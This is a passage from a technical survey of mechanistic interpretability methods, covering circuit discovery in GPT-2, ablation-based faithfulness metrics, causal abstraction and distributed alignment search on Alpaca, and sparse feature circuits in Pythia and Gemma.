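| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | from "to" to "Mary" | to the output: a lower logit for "Mary" |
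| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | varies | to the output: little, until the name movers are gone |

Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurrier attention patterns than the rest of their classes and act through the keys of the S-inhibition heads.

The S-inhibition heads could suppress "John" by passing on the name itself or its earlier position. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences where one or both of the signals pointed to the wrong name. The logit differences were:

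| | Position correct | Position inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Name correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Name inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The name and position signals both matter, but position matters more than twice as much. Their effects are nearly additive. Inverting the position lowered the logit difference by 4.54 when the name was correct and by 4.93 when it was not, so the interaction in the strict sense is only −0.39. The duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal. Patching them with an altered position did at least 88% as much damage as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads, while patching in other names at the same positions did less than 8% as much.

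The S-inhibition heads pass on information about "John", which does not include the answer, "Mary". The model outputs "Mary" only because the name movers turn that information into attention weights and copy the word that gets the most weight.

### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues defined three tests using the average logit difference, written F(M) for the whole model and F(C) for the circuit. To measure F(C), they ablated every attention head outside the circuit, replacing its output with the average of that output over sentences with three unrelated names, calculated separately for each template. The average keeps what these sentences have in common, such as the grammar, and removes what identifies the right name.

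The faithfulness test measures how close the circuit comes to the model's performance on the task. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's score of 3.56. A simpler circuit with only 13 of the heads came within 0.1 of the model, so the 87% is less impressive than it sounds.

Completeness is a harder test of whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same set of heads, K, is removed from both. The score is |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|, and it should be small for every K. The 13-head circuit failed when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes. The 26-head circuit passed those tests. The team then searched for the sets with the highest scores by adding one head at a time, and found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team couldn't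 say what the circuit was missing.

Wang and colleagues tested minimality, meaning whether every head is needed. For each head, they looked for a set K of other heads such that removing the head along with K gave a noticeably different result than removing K alone. For example, with the other three induction heads already removed, removing induction head 5.5 lowered the logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97. Every head passed, although for two of the backup heads the logit difference fell only from 0.45 to 0.41, a change of about 1% of the original difference.

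Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict an error. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, then repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" did not increase the errors. The prediction was correct, but it was not a very demanding test, and they acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

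### Heads that take over after an ablation

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the ablated network and found that other heads were now writing the correct name. They selected the eight with the largest effects, excluding heads that belonged to another class, and called them backup name movers. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers even before the ablation, and the others have various attention patterns. The effects of both negative name movers also became less negative, and head 10.7 even began to increase the logit difference.

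Someone who had only ablated the name movers could have concluded that they hardly matter. Path patching avoided this mistake because it freezes all the other heads while measuring one head's direct effect on the output, so the others can't compensate. The choice of experiment also affects which heads count as part of the circuit. The backup heads do little in the intact network, so a circuit meant to describe only normal behavior could leave most of them out. Wang and colleagues included them because they wanted the circuit to match the model after ablations too.

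The team suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Researchers have since found similar compensation, now usually called self-repair, in other settings. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when a language model recalls facts, knocking out one attention layer increases the effect of another. The paper also raises the question of which layer to hold responsible for the output, the one that has the effect in the intact network or the one that compensates, and an ablation alone does not answer this.

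*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how common self-repair is. It compared each head's direct effect on the correct token with the actual loss from ablating the head, and counted the shortfall as repair. The study ran this comparison on Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, over a million tokens of ordinary text. For each head, it used the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers were only partly repaired, so ablating them still caused a small, noticeable loss. Self-repair therefore also occurs outside sentences with two names.

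It is less clear whether backup components switch on when something breaks or whether they were responding all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a preprint from October 2026, argue for the second view. An ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a switch from a gradual response. They instead varied the signal from an important upstream component in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to its value on a prompt with the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured how much a downstream component contributed at each step. The contribution was close to a straight line:

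contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants for each component. For instance, a component with own = 1 and γ = −0.8 contributes 0.2 in the intact network and 1 when the signal is gone. An ablation would make it look as if the component had just woken up, although it followed the same rule throughout.

Most of their evidence comes from a task in which four larger models judge statements true or false. In that task, 68 of 81 downstream components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. In the GPT-2 circuit, the same law fitted seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach, all with negative slopes. The lines also predicted steps the team had left out of the fit, but those steps lay between the fitted ones, so another smooth curve might have predicted them equally well. Another limitation is that the team chose the 81 components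 partly because their weights had a readable connection to truth or falsity. If the account is correct, researchers could detect a backup component from its response to small changes, without first breaking the network.

### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the patching. ACDC starts with the whole graph of heads and MLP layers and works backward from the output. At each node, it goes through the incoming connections one at a time, replacing the value each carries with the value from a prompt with three unrelated names. It then compares the output probabilities with those of the intact model using KL divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes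 the connection.

An eight-minute run of ACDC on 50 sentences from one template left a circuit with nine heads. These nine were enough to do the task, and all were among the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. They included name movers and S-inhibition heads, but the ACDC paper's appendix contradicts itself on whether they also included previous-token heads. On another task, where GPT-2 must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

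ACDC found the negative name movers only with a much lower threshold, which also brought in many heads that Wang and colleagues had not described. When results were scored by logit difference instead of divergence, ACDC did not find them at any threshold, because these heads lower the logit difference and deleting them therefore counts as an improvement. ACDC also tends to keep only one of two connections when either is enough on its own, because it can delete the first one it tests without any loss.

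The study also scored how well ACDC separated the connections in the manual circuit from all the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With the settings described above, it scored 0.87. With the logit difference as its target it scored 0.59, and with zeros as the replacement values it scored 0.54. The manual circuit is an imperfect answer key, since the ACDC team had to fill in many of its 1,041 connections by joining every head in one class to every head in the next. Even so, settings that had seemed to be technical details decided whether the algorithm worked at all. (Patching each connection separately is also slow, and later methods estimate the effects from gradients.)

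### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Choices like these also affect the tests that researchers use to judge a finished circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit, which had scored 87%, and changed one choice at a time:

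| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | much higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Replace with values from one other prompt instead of an average | lower (clearly so only when ablating whole heads) |
| Keep each head at every word instead of only at its assigned word | lower |
| Calculate the average over more sentences | higher |
| Test only sentences where the repeated name comes first | higher than with the other order |

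The result in the first row, where the test keeps each head at its assigned word, is the hardest to reconcile with the circuit. Wang and colleagues describe the circuit in terms of connections, so the test that best fits their claim is to remove all other connections. A score above 100% means that the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage than the full model does, which suggests that the circuit leaves out something that normally reduces that advantage.

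The score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. If we average first, as Wang and colleagues did, the circuit recovers 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. If we calculate the percentages first, we get 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found a large difference between the two methods in the real data. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can match the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

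Part of this disagreement is legitimate, because different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing it with zero removes the positions, and the network fails. The ACDC study had tested its algorithms with replacements from other prompts but scored them against a circuit that was correct only for replacement with zero. After Miller and colleagues made the replacement method and the reference circuit consistent, all three algorithms in the comparison recovered the circuit perfectly.

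The same reasoning applies to Mary and John. Ablating with an average keeps the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Ablating with zeros removes that information, so the circuit must also include whatever supplies it. A figure such as 87% therefore needs to be reported with the ablation and prompts that produced it. This doesn't justify all the variation, because neither the order of averaging nor the spread between prompts that were supposed to require the same circuit corresponds to any difference in what the network computes.

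### Different signals into the same head

Some of that spread may come from the order of the names. In our sentence "Mary" comes before "John", but half the dataset has the repeated name first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to". Wang and colleagues averaged over both orders. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt.

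The method needs only one prompt and starts from a head that attends strongly from one word to another. It breaks the residual stream down into contributions from earlier components along particular directions, then removes the most important ones until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the attention, and the method repeats the process on the heads that produced them.

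When Franco and colleagues grouped GPT-2's circuits by similarity, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters, one for each order of the names. Many heads and signals were the same in both, but name mover 9.9 received very different signals at the same word. If the repeated name comes first, four heads mark the other name as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends to the name that matches. In our sentence, "Mary" is the first item, so head 9.9 can't use this match and relies on more general cues about parallel or repeated structure.

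This changes Wang and colleagues' account in one respect. They examined only the name movers' queries because they reasoned that the correct name comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. In Franco and colleagues' circuits for the other name order, the match depends on both the query and the key at the correct name. This finding also means that a single circuit for the whole dataset may mix two mechanisms, even though its list of heads looks the same for both.

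In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped mainly by wording, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then", rather than by name order. The explanation of the two mechanisms in GPT-2 is less certain than the clusters. Franco and colleagues found the clusters by comparing the circuits' connections and the directions of their signals, but the explanation rests on one representative circuit per cluster and on another language model's descriptions of the signals, which they call suggestive. The method also stops at MLP layers and does not trace what caused them to send a signal.

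## Comparing a price with two bounds in Alpaca: testing a proposed algorithm

Wang and colleagues worked backward from GPT-2's output and described an algorithm only after finding the circuit. Researchers can also start with an algorithm and test whether the network follows it. Causal abstraction is the theory behind such tests. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the variable affects the algorithm's output in the same way that changing that part affects the network's output.

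### Making the same swap twice

A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. We know that it gets the right answers, but not how. Suppose we guess that it adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to this partial sum. We can write our guess as a small program:

partial sum = first + second

output = partial sum + third

On [1, 3, 5] the partial sum is 4 and the output is 9. On [4, 5, 6] the partial sum is 9 and the output is 15. If we run the program on [1, 3, 5] again but replace the partial sum of 4 with the 9 from the other run, the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14.

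We then do the same to the network. If we suspect that a certain neuron holds the partial sum, we copy its value from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5] and check whether the output changes from 9 to 14. This is called activation patching, or an interchange intervention in research on causal abstraction. The input that supplies the value is the source, and the input that receives it is the base. We can use the program to predict exactly what the output should be after each patch.

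These predictions can distinguish algorithms that give the same output on every ordinary input. A network that adds the last two numbers first would also output 9 and 15, but its partial sums would be 8 and 11, so the swap should give 1 + 11 = 12.

Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often the predictions are right:

accuracy = (swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tested).

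A network can solve a task perfectly and still score badly if it uses a different algorithm from the proposed one. A good score, unlike a probe's accuracy, is also evidence about interactions, because to get one, the rest of the network has to add the third number to whatever value the neuron has.

### Learning where to swap

A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so swapping single neurons can miss it. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, instead looks for directions:

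1. Run the network on the base and the source, and save its activations at a chosen layer and token.
2. Multiply both vectors by an orthogonal matrix. This describes them along a new set of perpendicular axes without changing any lengths or angles, much like a rotation.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector.
4. Rotate the result back, and let the network finish its computation.
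5. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the same swap, and adjust the matrix by gradient descent so that the two agree more often. The network's own weights stay fixed.

If k is 1, this is the same as patching along a single direction v of length 1:

patched = base + (v·source − v·base) v.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the base activations are (1, 2) and the source activations are (3, 1). The amounts along v are 2.2 and 2.6, so the patch adds 0.4 times v and gives (1.24, 2.32). Both neurons change, but the amount along the perpendicular direction stays the same.

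DAS requires the researcher to choose k. Trying every k for a vector of 1,024 numbers could mean running the search 1,024 times. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k along with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 (keep the base's value) and 1 (take the source's value). An adjustable boundary separates the coordinates that change from those that do not. The boundary is blurred at first, so that gradient descent can move it, and becomes sharper during training. For the final test, every weight is either 0 or 1.

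### Four algorithms for one task

Wu and colleagues used this method on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. They asked it to say yes if a price was between two bounds and no otherwise. The amounts ranged from $0.00 to $9.99, and the bounds were $2.50 to $7.50 apart, because Alpaca made too many errors outside that range. Within it, Alpaca answered about 85% of the questions correctly.

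The team compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's ordinary answers could not show which one it used. Swaps can. Suppose the base has bounds of 2.00 and 6.00 and a price of 4.00, and the source has bounds of 5.00 and 9.00 and a price of 8.00. The answer to both is yes. The table shows what each algorithm predicts after a swap, and the best score that the team found for it at any layer and token:

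| Algorithm | Variable to swap | Answer after the swap | Best score | Score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the price is above the lower bound | yes | 90% | about 50% |
| Left and right boundary | the same, and whether the price is below the upper bound | yes | 86% | about 50% |
| Mid-point distance | the point halfway between the bounds | no (4.00 is too far from 7.00) | 70% | about 60% |
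| Bracket identity | the pair of bounds | no (4.00 is not between 5.00 and 9.00) | 72% | about 60% |

The first two algorithms scored at least as high as Alpaca's accuracy on the task. A score can exceed the accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects an error. The other two scored only 10 to 12 points above a random rotation. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the price against each bound. The first two algorithms are compatible, since the left-boundary algorithm doesn't specify how the network handles the upper bound.

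The second algorithm also specifies an interaction, because it combines its two checks with AND. If a network computed both checks but combined them differently, its output would differ from the algorithm's prediction on some of the swaps.

The low scores of the other two algorithms are weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss a variable that the network represents in a highly non-linear way. They also searched only from the price onward, apart from one earlier token as a control. The mid-point and the pair of bounds depend only on text before the price, so Alpaca might represent them at earlier tokens.

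### Where the checks appear, and whether they transfer

The team tested seven of the 32 layers. The scores for the boundary checks were high around layer 10 at a token just after the price, low at the next few tokens, and high again at the last token in later layers. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca finishes the checks by layer 10 and later copies the results to the last token. At layer 10, the left-and-right algorithm scored 83%, compared with 53% for a random rotation. Successful alignments typically used 5–10% of the 4,096 dimensions for each variable, which is still about 200 to 400 dimensions for one yes-or-no value. This result is less detailed than the GPT-2 circuit because it doesn't identify which heads or neurons make the comparisons.

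A search with 16.8 million adjustable numbers in its matrix could fit its training prompts without finding anything general, so the team also tested the alignments on changed prompts:

| Prompts | Alpaca's accuracy | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds always 5.49 and 8.49 (used to train a new alignment) | 94% | 94% |
| Bounds always 2.51 and 5.51 (same alignment, no retraining) | 95% | 95% |
| Irrelevant text before the instruction | 84% | 83% |
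| "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 84% | 83% |
| Only prompts that Alpaca gets right | 100% | 88% |
| Only prompts that Alpaca gets wrong | 0% | 71% |

The first two rows are for the left-boundary algorithm, and the rest are for the left-and-right-boundary algorithm. The alignments transferred with almost no loss to new bounds, added text and new answer words. With the new answer words, the scores fell mainly in the last layers at the final token, which suggests that Alpaca turns the result of the checks into a particular word there. On the prompts that Alpaca gets wrong, the pattern of scores across layers and tokens was similar to the main result (a correlation of 0.84). The team suggests that Alpaca may use the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly miss the right answer.

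### Patches that activate an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a patch along a direction can have the predicted effect even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

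Only h₃ both varies with the input and affects the output. The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it has the same value on every input.

When the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 5, their activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is (0.71, 0.71, 0), changes the base activations to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if we had swapped the input, but h₃ is still 1. The difference in h₁ between the two inputs has switched on h₂, and no input could produce (3, 2, 1).

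MLP layers offer many opportunities for this. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron activations are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues tested for the problem on the two-name task with Mary and John. They used DAS to find a direction for the position of the repeated name, once in the neurons of MLP layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. Then they removed the part of each direction that they identified as disconnected and patched along what was left:

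| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

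A fall of more than 100% means that GPT-2 gives the wrong name a higher score than the right one on average. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly increases the right name's advantage, yet patching a single direction within the layer removes almost half of it. Without its disconnected part, the MLP direction loses most of its effect, whereas the direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and the residual stream direction is a variable that GPT-2 uses.

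In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several of the researchers behind the Alpaca study, regard such effects as facts about how networks represent information rather than illusions. They argue that the test would also reject h₃, the unit that does carry the signal. They split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). In their calculation, patching along the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

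But the remainder has a length of about 0.45, and the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. If we rescale it, the output changes all the way to 5. The same happens with the supposedly illusory direction, because its remainder also points along (0, 2, 1). The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which has only one output number. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, because describing the hidden units along different axes would swap the two directions' roles.

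The reply's broader point still holds. Ordinary inputs also change a network's activations along disconnected directions, so a direction the network does use can have a disconnected part. Whether to dismiss the direction depends on how much of its effect remains without that part, not just on whether the part exists.

The two sides also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. In the reply, Wu and colleagues interpret 4.2% as a failure to find anything, compared with about 85% in Alpaca. They note that the logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer, for instance when the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. But the probabilities GPT-2 gives the two names are rarely that close on this task. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to the answer, so three components that each removed half of the logit difference would together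 change it.

Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion in factual recall, where they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. The reply's criticism is more convincing here, because a direction trained on one pair only has to produce the other fact's answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

This objection applies less to the Alpaca result than to claims about single MLP layers. The Alpaca patches changed the vector that passes from layer to layer, and Makelov and colleagues consider patches there less prone to the problem.

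### Alignments flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, which are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear alignments. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction on the alignment, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
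- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition means that the activations always identify the input, so a flexible enough alignment can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. The third condition means that the alignment can then turn the result of a swap into activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm predicts. The alignment therefore does the computation we wanted to attribute to the network.

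Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such alignments can be learned in practice. They used Pythia models and a simple two-name algorithm that finds the repeated name and outputs the other. With a non-linear alignment, this algorithm scored 100% on models with random weights, before any training. The largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible alignment scored nearly 100% throughout. A linear alignment came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. (The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, which cannot solve the task, so these results are a separate finding.)

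Flexible alignments can also make it harder to tell where a variable is. In a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (the objects match in both pairs or differ in both), linear alignments scored much worse at the third layer than at earlier layers. With non-linear alignments, this difference disappeared. A claim such as "Alpaca finishes the checks by layer 10" therefore depends on the kind of alignment the researchers allow.

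The theorem guarantees that an alignment exists, but not that it will work on inputs outside the training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment for the two-name task on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. They recommend linear alignments if there is reason to believe that the network represents the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh an alignment's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. Their results incline them towards linear alignments, but they say they can't formally justify this preference.

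Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but still defend causal abstraction. They separate the claim that a network implements an algorithm from the claim that the algorithm explains what the network does. They are willing to allow any alignment for the first claim, because we can use even a complicated one to control the network in the way the algorithm describes, but they require more for the second.

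They illustrate the difference with two circuits for the matching task. The first compares the objects in each pair and then checks whether the two results agree:

B₁ = (A₁ equals A₂), B₂ = (A₃ equals A₄), output = (B₁ equals B₂).

The second circuit computes the answer in one step from all four objects and stores it in D₂, which it copies to the output. It also computes D₁ = (A₁ equals A₂) but never uses it. We can translate the second circuit into the first by setting B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = (D₁ equals D₂). The translation is exact, so on the permissive view the second circuit implements the first algorithm. But changing D₁ alone doesn't change the second circuit's output. To imitate a change in B₁, we would also have to replace the rule that computes D₂. Geiger and colleagues agree that we might not want to explain an agent's success with the first algorithm if the agent used the second method.

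They think a good explanation should predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child compares shapes and faces by the first algorithm and can also tell up from down, we would expect the same algorithm to work for arrows. An alignment that depends on details of the original examples gives no reason to expect the algorithm to work in new cases. Geiger and colleagues think linear alignments are often suitable because such alignments are more likely to reflect how the network works. They knew of no case where a pretrained large language model represented a causal variable non-linearly. They do not require linearity in every case, since the right restriction may differ between systems and tasks.

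The two sides therefore agree more than they first seem to. Sutter and colleagues won't draw conclusions from causal abstraction without an assumption about how the network encodes information, whereas Geiger and colleagues need a restriction only for explanation. Both treat success on new inputs as an important test.

The Alpaca alignments were linear and passed that test on several kinds of changed prompts. As a control, Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a LLaMA model of the same size with random weights. Even with rotations, it found alignments that scored up to 69%, although always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. It could also find directions that made the random model output "dog" or "give". On the changed prompts, the random model's alignment scored 0%. This makes it unlikely that the boundary checks found in Alpaca are an artifact of the search, although another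 algorithm that the team didn't test might fit equally well.

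## Subject-verb agreement and a biased classifier: circuits of learned features

Wu and colleagues had to think of four algorithms before they could test them on Alpaca. Wang and colleagues found the two-name circuit in GPT-2 without guessing the algorithm first, but they described it in terms of attention heads. A head can do several unrelated jobs, so knowing that it belongs to a circuit doesn't tell us which of them the circuit uses. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, wanted units that a person could describe in a few words, and a way to find the important ones without deciding in advance what to look for. For their units, they used the features of sparse autoencoders.

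### Features and errors as nodes

In symbols, a sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector x of activations as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each v is a feature's direction, each f is how active that feature is, b is a constant vector, and ε is the reconstruction error. If we ran the network on the features alone, we would be studying a slightly different network, so Marks and colleagues keep the error. The full sum equals x exactly, so replacing x with it leaves the output unchanged while making the features and the error separate variables that we can patch. However, each error node is an entire vector that nobody can interpret.

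They applied this to Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and to Google's larger Gemma-2-2B. They trained their own autoencoders for Pythia and used public ones for Gemma. The Gemma autoencoders have 16,384 features each and cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of all 26 layers, for a total of almost 1.3 million features. Each feature counts as a separate node at every token of the prompt.

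They also checked that features are easier to understand than neurons. Raters, mostly machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, scored Pythia's features and neurons from 0 to 100 for interpretability. Random features averaged 52.8 and random neurons 32.6. Among those that mattered for the grammar task described below, features averaged 62.3 and neurons 30.2.

### Estimating a patch from a gradient

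Exact patching takes a separate run of the network for every variable, which is impractical with a million of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It uses the gradient of the output measure m with respect to each variable a. If this rate of change stayed constant, we could calculate the effect of a patch without running it:

change in m ≈ (gradient of m at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean),

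where a_clean is the variable's value on the original prompt and a_patch is its value on the other prompt. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients, give this estimate for every variable.

The rate is often not constant. Suppose m rises by 1 for each unit of a until a reaches 4.5, and stays flat after that. If a is 10 on the original prompt and 0 on the other, patching lowers m by 4.5. But the gradient at 10 is zero, so the estimate is 0 × (0 − 10) = 0, and the variable seems irrelevant. Patching in the opposite direction produces an overestimate, because the gradient at 0 is 1 and the estimate is therefore 1 × 10 = 10, more than twice the true change.

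Integrated gradients corrects for this by averaging the gradient over several values between the two. At the ten points 0, 1, 2, ..., 9, the gradient is 1 for the first five and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5. The estimate for the original patch is then 0.5 × (0 − 10) = −5. More points would bring it closer to −4.5.

Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 30 prompts. The plain gradient was usually accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was clearly better there, so they used it with ten points, although it is slower because it has to go through the network in stages. Attribution patching estimates the effect of changing one variable at a time, so when both members of an OR pair are on, even a perfect estimate would be zero for each.

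### From nodes to edges

The same idea works for connections. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) gives the score that edge attribution patching, or EAP, assigns to an edge from component u to a later component v:

score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL.

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the original and the altered prompt, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v. In the residual stream, a change in u's output changes v's input by the same amount, so the dot product estimates the effect of that change on the loss.

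Like attribution patching, EAP fails on flat responses. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on editing a model's knowledge, cites this as the reason some circuits lack important intermediate nodes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* proposes a remedy called EAP-IG, which replaces the single gradient with the average gradient over blends of the two prompts' input vectors, ranging from the altered prompt's to the original's.

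The weight of an edge between two features needs one more factor, because the network computes the later feature d from the earlier feature u. Marks and colleagues multiply three numbers: the change in u, the gradient of d with respect to u, and the gradient of m with respect to d. If u falls by 2, d changes by 0.5 per unit of u, and m changes by 3 per unit of d, the edge has a weight of −2 × 0.5 × 3 = −3. They hold all variables between u and d constant when calculating the gradient of d, so that it covers only the direct effect of u. They then discard every node and edge whose average effect is below a chosen threshold.

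### Agreement across a relative clause

After "The girls that the teacher sees", a model should continue with "have", although the nearest noun is singular. Marks and colleagues paired such prompts with versions where only the number of the subject differed ("The girl that the teacher sees") and measured the difference between the log probabilities of the two verb forms. In both models, the circuit works roughly like this:

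1. At "girls", features detect a plural noun. Some of their influence goes directly to features that promote plural verbs.
2. At "that", other features detect the start of a phrase that modifies the subject.
3. At "sees", features detect the end of that phrase, and attention brings the number of the subject to this position.
4. Features at this position promote verb forms that match the subject, such as "have".

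Gemma also has features that track whether a noun phrase is singular or plural. They stay active on every token of a phrase with a plural head noun, except those in a singular phrase inside it. In both models, more than 85% of the features in this circuit also appear in the circuit for prepositional phrases, as in "The secretaries near the cars have", so the models seem to handle the two structures in much the same way.

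To measure faithfulness, Marks and colleagues replaced everything outside a circuit C with its average and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every node averaged. For completeness they removed the circuit instead and measured how much performance remained, which should be close to zero. They did both on new prompts, for circuits of different sizes:

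| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature and error nodes that give most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons that give half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Feature nodes to remove before the model fails | a few | a few |
| Neurons to remove before it fails | hundreds | thousands |
| Nodes in the circuit described above | 86 | 223 |
| Faithfulness of that circuit | 0.21 | 0.21 |

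These numbers favour features, but an error node contains far more information than a neuron, so the counts aren't really comparable. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes of the residual stream, no circuit of any size performed well. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP layers did less harm. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the ablation tests, because early features respond to specific words and the new prompts used different words.

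The last two rows show the more serious problem. The four-step account comes from circuits that recover only about a fifth of the models' performance. The researchers kept the circuits small so they could label every node, and we don't know whether the rest of the computation follows the same steps.

Marks and colleagues also automated the process by grouping text that Pythia predicted well into thousands of clusters and tracing a circuit for each. One cluster contained sequences such as "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter". In its circuit, one feature detects that the word before "3" has appeared again and copies the 3, and a more general feature for succession turns the 3 into a 4. The circuit contained several narrow copying features alongside the general ones, although the cluster had looked like a single behaviour with a single mechanism. The researchers did not test how good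 the circuits are, and they describe this as an open problem.

### Removing gender from a classifier

A stronger test of a circuit is whether anyone can use it for something. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies, but the training set included only male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, and nothing in the training data indicated whether the classifier was meant to predict gender or profession. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia's or Gemma's activations, and they tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

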